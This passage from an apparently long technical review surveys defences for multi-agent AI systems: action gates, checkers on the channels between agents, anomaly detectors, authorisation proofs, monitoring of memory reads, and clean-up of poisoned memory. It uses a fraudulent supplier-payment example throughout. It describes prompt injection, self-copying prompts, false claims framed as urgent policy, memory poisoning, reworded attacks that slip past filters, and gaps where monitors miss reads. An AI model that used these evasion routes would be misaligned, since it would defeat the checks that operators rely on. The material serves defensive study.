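- If any of these checks fails, the gate refuses to sign and reports which one.

The gate was applied to 240 recorded runs with signed manifests, half of them with the hostile line. This needed no new model calls, because the gate either leaves a manifest unchanged or stops the run.

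| Model | Unsafe commits with hostile line, before → after gate | Benign requests refused | Refused requests that would have ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% → 0% | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.9% → 0% | 11.1% (4 of 36) | 1 |
| gemma-4-12b | 97.2% → 0% | 22.2% (8 of 36) | 0 |

The gate reduced correct completions by less than its refusal rates suggest. Of the 22 benign requests it refused on Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in unsafe commits, and in 11 the system had already abstained or failed without the gate. Correct completions fell by 8.3 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 2.8 on gpt-oss-20b, and did not fall on gemma-4-12b.

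In the runs with the hostile line, the gate prevented 76 unsafe commits. The manifests behind all 76 failed the fourth check, which looks for missing requirements. Separating the user's text from forwarded material changed no decisions, but it may still be useful, since the hostile lines followed three fixed templates and the researchers had taken some of the gate's word lists from those templates. They call the result a best case and haven't tested reworded attacks.

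The gate could also fail when a requirement is phrased politely. For example, the employee might write, "Please make sure finance has confirmed the account before you pay." This contains none of the words the gate checks for, so the gate won't detect the omission if the orchestrator leaves the condition out. If the orchestrator correctly lists the condition as mandatory, the gate won't sign, because the quote lacks a word such as "must".

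An attacker could also keep the right quote and change the predicate. In the computer-access example, the item could quote the sentence saying that `vendor_vpn` must be 0, while its predicate requires 1. The setting allows both values, so the gate would accept the item. The researchers also propose two checks that they haven't tested. One would ask the user or an approver to confirm requirements that authorise irreversible or external actions, which might catch this change. The other would store a hash of the request and the results of the checks in the signed manifest, so that a receiver could run the checks again.

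Even a correct predicate only compares values in the agents' decision. The employee's condition could be written as the rule `pay_invoice` = 1 ⇒ `account_confirmed` = 1, but the merger could satisfy it just by setting `account_confirmed` to 1. To prevent this, the payment software would have to fill in that value from the finance team's call log.

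## Can checkers stop false content from spreading through a group of agents?

When a check misses an error in one handoff, later agents may rely on that error. Suppose the research agent tells the group that Halden now uses account 4417. An invoice agent copies the number onto a payment form. A compliance agent compares the form with the research agent's message and approves it because the account numbers match. To the orchestrator, three agents now appear to support the number, although it all comes from one web page.

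### How one error becomes a shared premise

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process like an infection. In their model, an agent has adopted an error if its output states the error or depends on it. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted it. After each round of messages,

new *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. β is the chance that an error passes from one agent to a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops an error it has adopted.

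When the researchers fitted the model to groups in which agents broadcast to each other, β was 0.37. In each round, an agent therefore has a 37% chance of adopting the error if it reads messages from one agent that has it, and a 75% chance if it reads messages from three. The fitted δ was at most 0.025 in every layout they tried, so agents rarely corrected themselves.

The model predicts that a small error will grow if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its agents feed into each other. For four agents that all read one another, ρ is 3 and βρ is 1.11, far above δ. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is only a rough guide. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0, but an error can still pass from each agent to the next.

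They also tested six common agent frameworks by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent adopted the error, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. In systems with a central agent, the spread depended heavily on where the error started. On LangGraph, an error that started with the central agent reached the whole system, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. The central agent's messages are therefore a good place for a checker.

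The attack's success also depended on how the attacker presented the false claim. Simply inserting it rarely affected the final result, but presenting it as company policy or an urgent security fix succeeded in 77% to 100% of tasks on five frameworks and 32% to 52% on the sixth, CrewAI.

Agents can spread instructions as well as facts, and an instruction can include an order to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of hostile prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied such prompts in a simulated laboratory with seven agents. Without a defence, the system avoided the attacker's outcome in 76.7% of runs. The best defence raised this to 90% by giving each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request and warned its colleagues. But the defences tested tended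 to make agents less willing to follow harmless but unusual requests. A checker outside the agents might avoid that side effect, although it can also block legitimate work.

### Checking each channel

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put gates on six channels. These carry text from the user to a planner, from the planner to three workers, from tools and memory to the workers, from the workers to memory and a verifier, and from the combined answers to the agent that writes the reply. Each gate does the following:

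1. It splits the text into sentences and computes an embedding for each one.
2. It compares them with 20 known attack phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions.
3. If the highest similarity is at least 0.60, it blocks the text.
4. If the highest similarity is between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences.
5. Otherwise, it passes the text on unchanged.

The verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rates the safety of each remaining worker's answer five times. It can miss unsafe answers whose ratings vary widely but have a safe average. In the GPT-5 runs, 69 of the 354 answers with this pattern came from runs in which the attack succeeded. The published pseudocode drops an answer only if its ratings are both low and inconsistent, so an answer that scored 0 all five times would pass. The paper's text, however, says that a low average is enough for rejection.

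The researchers tested the system on 30 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They counted an attack as successful if the final answer contained the marker "ATTACK_SUCCESS". The table shows attack success without and then with ChannelGuard.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the user's request | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
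| Instruction in a tool result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Reworded instruction in the request | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

Only the large drops on Qwen and Llama in the first row were statistically significant. Reworded false content got past the gates, as it got past the text filters for memory.

A low attack success rate doesn't show which part of the system stopped the attacks, so Hossain and colleagues recorded what first stopped each one. The next table covers 90 attacks per model, all made through tools or memory.

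| Model | Without ChannelGuard | With ChannelGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Azure | Provider's filter 54, model 36 | Gates 32, provider's filter 22, model 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model 90 | Gates 36, model 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model 90 | Gates 50, model 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Model 84, attack succeeded 6 | Gates 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model 90 | Gates 90 |

The gates blocked 298 of these 450 attacks, but only six had succeeded without them. Their main benefit here is that they would remain if the developer switched to a weaker model or a provider without a filter. The test's design also somewhat favored the gates, because three of the 20 phrases contain the marker itself, and one of those three was the closest match in about half of the blocks on Qwen and Llama. When the researchers replaced the marker with a random token, the gates still blocked nearly all the attacks on those models,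 so they were also matching the surrounding wording.

With the gates on, the system wrongly refused one of the 30 harmless questions on GPT-5, down from two without them, and none on Qwen or Llama. Accuracy on 30 GSM8K maths problems did not change on any of the three models. These are easy tests for false blocks, because ordinary trivia and maths questions look nothing like the attack phrases. A company's notes about past security incidents would be a harder test.

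The tests did not include attacks on the embedding model or the verifier, and they used instructions as the hostile content. The message about Halden's account contains no instruction, so it would probably pass every gate.

### Removing a claim without stopping the work

Xie and colleagues built a checker that splits each message into short statements and compares them with a graph of statements it has already confirmed. It passes statements that follow from the confirmed ones and sends contradictions back to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it either looks up the remaining statements or forwards them with a warning. If the company had already confirmed account 2086 for Halden, the checker could return the claim about 4417 and let the rest of the message through after a rewrite.

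They tested this on three frameworks against other checkers. The figures are averages over runs with attacks.

| Checker | Final result free of the error | Usable result, free of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% |
| A guard on the routes between agents | 76% | 16% |
| Claim checker, three settings | 89–94% | 88–93% |

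AGrail often kept the error out by interrupting the task, so it looks fairly effective at blocking errors but less so when usable results are counted. The claim checker could remove one statement and keep the rest.

When the researchers kept detection but turned off blocking and correction, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, about the same as with no defence. The lookups relied on GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base the researchers built, so a company would need its own reliable knowledge base. Every run in the table contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the checker removes true statements from ordinary work. The researchers also didn't test the checker against attackers who change their approach after seeing how the agents respond.

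### Looking for the odd one out

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) examines the whole pattern of messages. It represents each agent's answer in each round as a point in a graph, with links showing which agent read whose answer. A small neural network compresses the graph and tries to reconstruct it. An agent whose answer or links are hard to reconstruct gets a high anomaly score, and the system removes the highest-scoring agent before the next round.

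The main tests had four agents with the same role discuss questions from standard benchmarks. In one test, an attacker made one agent argue for a wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers with GPT-4o.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Fact checking (FEVER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, no defence | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| Challenger: agents check each other's messages | 45.2% | 49.3% | 20.8% |
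| Inspector: an extra agent checks and rewrites messages | 38.6% | 44.7% | 22.9% |
| DyLAN: selects agents, but not for security | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% |

GUARDIAN did much better than ordinary debate but only one to two percentage points better than DyLAN, so most of the benefit may come from dropping weak contributors, which DyLAN also does. The two methods that ask a model to judge messages did surprisingly badly, and on general knowledge both resulted in far lower accuracy than using no defence.

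Zhou and colleagues don't report how often GUARDIAN removed a sound agent, but their detection rate gives a rough estimate. This rate is the share of rounds in which the agent GUARDIAN flagged was faulty, with more weight on early rounds. It ranged from 67% to 95% with GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that 5% to 33% of removals were of sound agents. They didn't test groups in which every agent was sound, but as described, GUARDIAN would still remove an agent from such a group if its members hadn't yet agreed.

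The attacks targeted a single agent or the messages sent to it. If three of four agents had read the false Halden note, the agent with the right account number would be the anomaly, and it would also lose a majority vote. Agents with different jobs would also be harder to compare, because a payment agent's messages normally look different from a research agent's. The tests didn't include either case, or an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

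### Comparing an agent's answer with its work

A trace is a record of what happened during a task, including tool calls, results and messages. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, use traces to measure how an attack spreads. They run each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once under attack, and score how much each agent's output changes. Then they calculate

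harm amplification = change across all agents ÷ change in the attacked agents

Their test system has seven finance agents, including specialists in risk, fraud and compliance. A decision gate, which also runs on a language model, makes the final choice and is meant to reject a request if a required specialist objects. The researchers wrote three scenarios for each of four kinds of attack: one compromised agent, several colluding agents, false information in shared context, and a delayed trigger. Each scenario had 100 requests, half of which triggered the attack.

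With no defence, harm amplification averaged 3.9 when one agent was compromised and about 1.5 for the other kinds of attack. Harm amplification is a ratio, so it can fall without any reduction in total harm. In a scenario about stock prices, the defence lowered it from 3.4 to 1.5, but only because the attacked agent's own output changed more. The change across all agents stayed at 0.55.

That defence, IntegrityGuard, is a model-based checker that runs when a specialist finishes its part of the task. It receives the assignment, the tool calls and results, and the final answer, then looks for three problems:

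- The agent worked on a different subject, such as another customer's account.
- Its answer contradicts its tool results.
- It followed an injected instruction.

If the specialist hasn't already reported the problem, IntegrityGuard replaces the answer with a blocking message. The comparison included a prompt-based defence called React-sandwich and two existing guards, LlamaFirewall and ToolSafe.

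| Defence | One agent | Collusion | Shared context | Delayed trigger | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% | 71% | 60% | 0–3% |
| React-sandwich | 57% | 63% | 68% | 69% | 0–2% |
| LlamaFirewall | 33% | 44% | 50% | 40% | 20–30% |
| ToolSafe | 47% | 63% | 68% | 65% | 4–9% |
| IntegrityGuard | 25% | 12% | 5% | 8% | 12–40% |

The middle columns give attack success rates. IntegrityGuard had the lowest rate for every kind of attack, but it also blocked many legitimate requests. It did worst when a compromised risk agent understated the danger of a request. Half of those attacks still succeeded, and 44% of legitimate requests failed. With LlamaFirewall, 36% of those attacks succeeded and 24% of legitimate requests failed. A risk rating is partly a judgement, so there may be no tool result that clearly contradicts a false one.

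Rahman and colleagues excluded malicious tools and attackers who adapt to the defence. A false tool result could defeat this kind of check. If the supplier database wrongly returned account 4417 and the agent repeated it accurately, the answer would still match the trace.

### Four controls in one system

Several controls can cover different routes through the same system. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 ways of injecting instructions into a system with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. With four controls in place, the overall success rate of the injections fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

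| Control | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 91% fewer successful injections between agents |
| Cleaning text at every boundary between agents or tools | 78% fewer successful injections through outside content |
| Giving each agent only the tools its role needs | Removed every route to extra privileges |
| Looking for unusual message patterns | Detected 84% of attempts to spread an attack through the orchestrator |

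These percentages are for different attacks, so they don't show how much of the overall drop each control caused. Neither the signatures nor the limit on tools depends on recognising hostile text. The limit would stop the research agent from paying anyone, but the payment agent needs its payment tool and could still misuse it after reading a false message.

The workshop presentation gives no false-block rate or number of trials, so the 4.2% figure is hard to compare with the other results. It reports that adaptive attackers succeeded over 85% of the time against single defences, but gives no adaptive-attack success rate for the four controls together.

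### When the checker reads the attack

A model-based checker has the same basic weakness as the agents it protects, because the text it judges enters its own context. A hostile message can claim that the security team has already approved it, or tell the checker to return a safe verdict. The checker can also make a mistake. With Inspector, which rewrites messages, this might do serious harm because a bad rewrite adds a new error to the discussion. Ordinary code can't obey an instruction hidden in a message, and in the handoff tests described earlier it also caught more bad decisions than a model did.

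A developer can limit the damage an attacker does through a checker by running it in a fresh context, without tools or memory access, and giving it only the material it needs. The developer can also restrict its output. If the checker can return only "pass" or "block", an attacker who controls its answer can change the verdict but can't use it to send new instructions. ChannelGuard's verifier comes close to this because it returns only a number. IntegrityGuard also writes a reason and includes it in the blocking message to the orchestrator, so hostile text could influence another agent even after a correct block. A developer could keep the reason in a log and send the orchestrator a fixed code instead.

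Isolation can't keep the attack away from a checker that has to read it. Removing more of the input also removes evidence. IntegrityGuard, for example, needs the tool results to find a contradiction, but those results may contain the hostile text. None of these studies compared the same checker with and without isolation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

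## Where should a check be enforced, and what should happen when it fails?

An accurate check protects a system only if its result changes what the system does next. The system can add the result to the agent's prompt as a warning and let the model decide, or it can send the result to an action gate, which is code that must approve a payment before it goes to the bank. The model can ignore a warning and still send the money, but the gate is ordinary code that blocks a refused payment whatever the model argues.

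### Requests and completed actions

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three powers that are easy to confuse: delivering a message, authorising an action and carrying it out. In the paper's example, one agent forwards a signed claim that someone has approved a $100 expense. The forwarding agent may have no right to sign approvals and no access to the payment tool. The agent that receives the claim then decides whether to request the payment.

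An experiment with 48 tasks gave four models invalid proofs of authorisation. It measured how often each model requested the protected action and how often the tool carried it out.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column occur because the tool's code rejects every invalid proof, so they don't measure how careful the models are. A developer who counted only completed actions would think Llama was as careful as Claude, and might discover the difference after connecting Llama to a tool without a gate.

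Models can't verify a signature by reading a description of it. Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of faulty proof, and only outdated proof made a large difference to requests in at least three of the models. The models could read the date in the text, but they needed the tool to detect a bad signature.

Telling a model who sent a claim didn't help it judge the claim either. In another test, the models read the same claim whether it was true or false, so they had no way to tell which it was. Adding a verified identity made Nemotron request the action less often in both cases. Its rate fell from 50% to 0% when the claim was false and by 57 percentage points when it was true. Llama requested the action in 98.3% of the false cases with or without the identity, and Claude in none.

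### How many signers an attacker needs

The gate in these tests accepts a proof if it meets three conditions:

- The signatures cover this exact action, including its object and scope.
- The proof is recent enough.
- The signers include a group that the policy accepts.

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest group the policy accepts. The cut is 1 if any one of three managers can approve a payment, and 2 if any two of them must. A policy that accepts either two managers or the finance director alone has a cut of 1, because an attacker needs only the director's key.

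An attacker below the cut can't construct a valid proof of a false claim if the keys are independent and honest signers don't approve claims without support. At the cut, the gate offers no further protection. Suppose the company requires one signature from finance, and an intruder with a finance clerk's key signs a statement that Halden confirmed account 4417 by phone. The signature is genuine and recent, and it names the right payment. The gate approves the payment because it doesn't check whether the call took place.

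A test with Llama produced this pattern: none of the false claims led to an action when too few signers were compromised, and all of them did when enough were. Claude and Nemotron didn't qualify because they failed the test's preliminary behaviour checks, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how a typical model would behave.

Requiring more signatures raises the cut, but it may also make the agent less willing to do legitimate work. In an earlier test under a two-of-three rule, Claude took only 0.8% of its opportunities to perform a justified action. A recent proof can also rest on stale evidence, for example if Halden cancels an invoice after finance has approved it. A gate that looked up the invoice and the call log itself would catch both problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, but haven't tested this.

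### Leaving no route around the gate

A gate works only if every route to the action passes through it, a condition called complete mediation. Zhu and colleagues mark each route from an agent to an action as guarded or unguarded, and their 0% result applies only to guarded routes.

In the Halden case, the payment tool might check every transfer, but if the agent also has a web browser logged in to the company's bank, it could make a refused transfer on the bank's website. An old payment script or another agent with its own bank access would create the same gap. The most reliable fix is for only the gate to hold the bank credentials, so that the bank rejects transfers from anywhere else. Listing forbidden routes in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because it relies on the model to obey and on the developer to think of every route.

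### When a monitor can't see a memory read

Monitoring has a similar requirement. Many companies log the tools an agent calls, and a monitor could search those logs for an agent that reads its memory and then sends data outside the company. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines when this would work.

If the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, the log must contain a memory read before the harmful action. As expected, Leong found one in all 289 successful attacks of this kind. But many frameworks search the memory automatically and add the results to the prompt before the model starts. The agent then never calls a memory tool, so a log of its tool calls doesn't include the read.

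Leong compared the two designs using GPT-4.1 and an attack modelled on MINJA. When the agent had to search its memory with a tool, the log included its read of the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks, compared with none of the 141 successful attacks in which the framework supplied the record. Those 141 attacks came from only nine distinct scenarios, one fewer than the study's minimum, so Leong treats the comparison as suggestive.

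A monitor is guaranteed to record the read only if every path from the stored text to the action includes a logged read. Developers can meet this condition by logging the framework's own searches, which existing monitoring standards support.

Even with a complete log, this pattern is a poor basis for an alarm, because useful agents also read memory before acting. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, Leong's detector flagged 24.7% of those where using memory was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real.

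An earlier version of the paper recommended using the detector as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. Leong withdrew that advice after testing it. The recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and requiring a flag from both the detector and the recipient check still flagged 58 of them (45%). A company that pays suppliers would have the same trouble, since almost every payment goes to an outsider and many rely on stored notes. It is more useful for a payment gate to check whether the entry that supplied the account number may authorise a payment.

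### What to do after a refusal

Ouyang and Hou's gate asks that question using MemLineage's trust labels, and it can respond to a failed check in several ways. For a payment to account 4417, the options would be:

- **Refuse.** The company pays nothing, and the agent learns that its request relied on untrusted content.
- **Ask the user.** The payment waits for an employee's decision.
- **Remove and retry.** Code deletes the untrusted note from the prompt, and the agent tries again.
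- **Substitute and retry.** Code replaces 4417 with the number in a trusted source, such as the company's supplier registry, and records the change.

They compared three of these responses on the six AgentDojo banking tasks described earlier, each paired with an attack. They tested both the agent that trusted its tools and an ordinary agent. Only one of the attacks worked on the ordinary agent when it had no defence. All three responses stopped every attack but differed in how much work the agents finished.

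| Response | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, trusting agent | Calls refused, trusting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Refuse | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove and retry | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Substitute and retry | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

With the ordinary agent, removing the text and retrying led to an average of 5.17 refused calls per task, because the model often tried to follow the same untrusted instruction again. Substitution led to an average of 0.33 refused calls. With only six pairs, the difference between four and five completed tasks could easily be chance, but the difference in refused calls is large.

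The test favored substitution because the researchers took the trusted recipient and amount from the benchmark's correct answers. A real company would need a source that is protected and up to date. If Halden had really changed banks and the registry still listed its old account, substitution would send the money to the old account. When a trusted source disagrees with a new value, asking an employee seems safer than choosing automatically. When there was no trusted value, Ouyang and Hou's gate refused the payment.

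Checking each value separately also allows more tasks to finish than distrusting the whole prompt. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted text, a rule that refused every sensitive action when the prompt contained untrusted text allowed none to finish. The gate that checked individual values allowed nine to finish and blocked every value the attacker supplied.

A system can also continue without memory. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, this stopped all three kinds of attack, but the agent completed none of the four harmless workflows because they all depended on a stored entry. Continuing without memory would be a reasonable fallback for the Halden payment if the agent could get everything it needed from the invoice and the registry.

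The information given with a refusal may matter as much as the refusal. After 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the agents an up-to-date copy of the official record, and every agent then chose a safe step, such as asking for confirmation. They didn't test refusals without the record. A developer should still limit retries, as the signed handoffs did by allowing one correction. If the system asks a person instead, the request should show the exact payment and where the account number came from, and the approval should cover only that payment, as in TMA-NM.

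### Finding the entry that caused the harm

A refusal stops one payment but leaves the false note in memory. If a payment has already gone through, someone has to find out which note caused it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this by repeating the harmful task without one memory at a time:

influence of an entry = harm in the original run − harm when the entry is missing

Suppose paying account 4417 counts as a harm of 1 and paying the right account counts as 0. If the agent pays account 4417 with the Halden note and the right account without it, the note's influence is 1. A company would have to run these trials with a dummy payment tool to avoid paying the invoice again.

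MemAudit also compares each entry with similar ones and gives it a higher inconsistency score if it contradicts them. It combines this score, weighted 0.4, with the influence score, weighted 0.6, and deletes the entries that rank highest.

Tan and colleagues tested the clean-up against MINJA on question answering and online shopping, using three models for each task. Before the clean-up, between 50% and 83% of attacks succeeded. Afterwards, no attacks succeeded in five of the six combinations of task and model, and 10% succeeded in the sixth. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference. When only one of the two scores was used, 28% to 50% of attacks still succeeded.

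These results may depend on careful tuning. When influence was weighted at 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, 19% to 40% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers compared the weights on the same tasks they used for the main results, so 0.6 might not be the best choice elsewhere. They also don't report how many genuine memories MemAudit deleted.

MemAudit failed abruptly once enough memory entries were poisoned. When GPT-4o was answering questions, no attacks succeeded after a clean-up with 20% of entries poisoned, but 60% succeeded with 25% poisoned. On the shopping task, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 87% as the poisoned share rose from 15% to 24%.

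Checking memory by removing one note at a time can miss tampering when notes are redundant. If two notes both give the wrong account, 4417, removing either one leaves the other, so the agent still pays that account and neither note appears to have any influence. The notes also look less anomalous because they agree with each other. Testing pairs of notes would expose this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of notes.

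The method also works only if someone notices the harm and there is enough information to repeat the task. A log of the entries the framework retrieved would help, even though Leong found that memory reads are a poor warning sign.

### Quarantine and deletion

During an investigation, the company can quarantine suspect entries, keeping them but excluding them from searches. This is easy to reverse if an entry turns out to be true. Lin and colleagues describe a similar approach in Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each stored procedure to the task records behind it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system excludes the procedures that depend on it from search until they are repaired.

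Once the company confirms the fraud, it can delete the note and add a tombstone to the log so that nobody later accepts an old copy. But summaries and procedures derived from the note may remain. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) on agents that learn new skills from their earlier work. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

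Deleting all the descendants can destroy a lot of legitimate memory. LinEra, another system in the survey, records every source the model could see when it wrote a summary and treats the summary as dependent on all of them. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions at once, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A system that writes summaries from small groups of sources therefore loses much less memory when sources are deleted, and it can rebuild the deleted summaries from the sources that remain.

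Lin and colleagues also point out that a deleted entry can survive in an agent's current plan or cached working state. If the payment agent has already planned a transfer to 4417, deleting the note won't change the plan. The company would have to stop the task and restart it with clean memory.

### Rolling back the whole memory

Tan and colleagues suggest returning the memory to an earlier state when poison has spread too widely to remove piece by piece. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write. Restoring a snapshot makes it the active version and the only one the agent can read. The user can choose a version by number or describe the change to undo in ordinary words, and the system matches that description against short descriptions of past changes.

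Some commercial services can restore an earlier version of a single entry. That would fix the Halden note but leave any summaries of it untouched. A full rollback would remove the summaries too, along with every legitimate note from the past three weeks. The company could reduce the loss by reviewing those notes and adding back the ones that don't depend on the Halden page.

In tests on long conversations, ChronoMem's agents answered questions more consistently with the restored memory than agents that were only told to ignore later information. But the result depends on picking the right snapshot. A snapshot saved after the research agent wrote the fraudulent Halden note would bring the note back, so an employee should check the date before restoring it.

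A rollback can also undo deletions that the company needs to keep. If a customer asked it to erase personal data last week, a snapshot from last month still contains that data. Lin and colleagues therefore require that

restored memory = old snapshot, with all current deletions and access limits applied

The log of deletions must stay outside the rollback, or the system would forget what it had to remove.

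None of these methods reverses an action outside the memory, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Restoring last month's notes won't return the money sent to account 4417, so the company still has to ask the bank to recall the payment.

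## How much time and useful work do the checks cost?

Recalling a payment is slow and may fail, so a company might want to check everything its agents read, send and do. Whether this is practical depends on the kind of check. Code that compares labels or hashes usually takes a few milliseconds at most, while a model-based checker takes about as long as one of the agent's own steps. Either kind can also block legitimate work, which may be a bigger problem than the delay.

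### Measured overheads

| Defence | What the researchers measured | Cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | One decision by the action gate | 0.0013 ms | The gate alone |
| Model judge, for comparison with TMA-NM | One judgement | About 2,000 ms | One model call |
| PoEM | One check of a ledger with 1,000 events | 1.46 ms | Ledger kept in working memory |
| PCM | Verifying one message | 0.8 or 1.2 ms (medians for two programs) | Python on one Apple computer |
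| PCM | Size of one message with its evidence | 1.9 to 11.7 KB (medians by type of claim) | Honest messages only |
| MemLineage | Writing one entry | 0.21 ms | One processor core, one operation at a time |
| MemLineage | Verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries | 0.72 ms | Same |
| SMSR | Answering one question by vote | 10 model calls instead of 1 | Five runs, each with a judge |
| MIRROR | Sending messages over five routes | No extra tokens | MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, simulated routes |
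| Model judge, for comparison with MIRROR | Checking the same messages | 35 times the tokens | Same |

Checks that run as ordinary code take negligible time compared with a model call. Rahman and Kim timed a call to GPT-4o-mini at 1,218 ms, and checking PoEM's ledger added 0.12% to that time. But at the same speed per event, checking a ledger of a million events would take about 1.5 seconds, longer than the model call, unless the system checked only the new entries. Storage is less of a problem, since a million events at about 200 bytes each would take up about 200 MB.

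Ghosh found that PCM's evidence typically made a message with one claim 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without it. The largest type, with three claims, would be about 3,000 tokens if a model had to read it. Only the verifier needs the evidence, so it adds to network traffic but not to the cost of running the model.

### What the timings leave out

Rahman and Kim's timing excludes saving the ledger to disk so that it survives a crash, and handling several agents writing at once. Ouyang and Hou also measured MemLineage without simultaneous use, and their figures assume the system already knows how much each parent influenced a new entry. If a model-based checker estimates this influence, every write needs at least one model call, and the total time is no longer below a millisecond.

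Ghosh ran the signer and the executor in one process and fetched web pages from a local server, so the PCM timings include no real network delay. A sender must also wait about one second after an action before the log can provide evidence of it, which would delay an agent that reports results immediately after acting. The receiver then verifies the message in about a millisecond.

The largest omission is people's time. Louck's 1.3 microseconds covers the gate's decision, but not the time needed to ask the user or to query a bank and a supplier registry. An employee who takes one minute to confirm a payment would take as long as 30 calls to the model judge.

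### What a model-based check adds

Lun and colleagues compared MIRROR with a model that judged messages between agents. MIRROR uses no extra tokens because it makes its copies with ordinary code. The researchers didn't measure how long it takes to send the copies, though they acknowledge that this delay is MIRROR's main overhead at runtime.

The judge's 35-fold token use comes from one framework, MetaGPT, and doesn't apply to every model-based checker. The checker in Chen and colleagues' handoff tests raised token use by only about half. A judge might also detect a sender's mistake, while MIRROR detects only changes made in transit.

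In separate tests on two other frameworks, the judge's false blocks varied enormously.

| Task | Legitimate outputs blocked, AutoGen | Legitimate outputs blocked, CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0% | 10.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0% | 40.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0% | 44.2% |

Lun and colleagues suggest that the judge stopped so many attacks partly because it blocked too much. That explanation fits the CAMEL results but not the AutoGen ones, where the judge was close to ideal apart from the number of tokens it used. A developer would therefore need to measure false blocks on the system that will use the judge.

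Voting also multiplies model calls. Sharma estimates that running SMSR's five attempts in parallel would take about twice as long as a single answer and cost roughly $0.001 per question with Claude Haiku 4.5. With one poisoned entry among 20, the bound on attack success falls from 10.4% with 10 calls to 7.1% with 14 and 3.4% with 22.

### A budget for 26 checks

Suppose a month-end task involves 12 memory reads, 10 handoffs and 4 payments, with one check on each. If the checks run one after another, the total is

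26 × 1.5 ms = 39 ms with ordinary code

26 × 2 s = 52 s with a model-based checker

A 39 ms delay is too short to notice. An extra 52 seconds might be acceptable for an overnight task, but not for an employee waiting for an answer.

False blocks add up as well. If each check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate cases, and these errors are independent, the chance that a clean run finishes without an interruption is

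0.98²⁶ ≈ 59%

If each of the 26 checks in a run is right 98% of the time on legitimate cases, and their errors are independent, about two clean runs in five would be interrupted. The errors may not be independent, because an unusual supplier could trigger several checks in the same run. If all 26 checks always made the same mistakes, 2% of clean runs would be interrupted.

If errors are independent, each check would need a false-block rate of about 0.2% for 95% of clean runs to finish. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. If a check blocks none of 30 harmless cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-block rate is still about 11%. To lower that limit to 0.2%, a developer would need roughly 1,900 harmless cases with no false blocks.

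### Sending only some cases to an expensive check

A cascade runs a cheap check first and uses an expensive one only for cases that the cheap check can't settle. The average cost is

expected cost per case = *c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂

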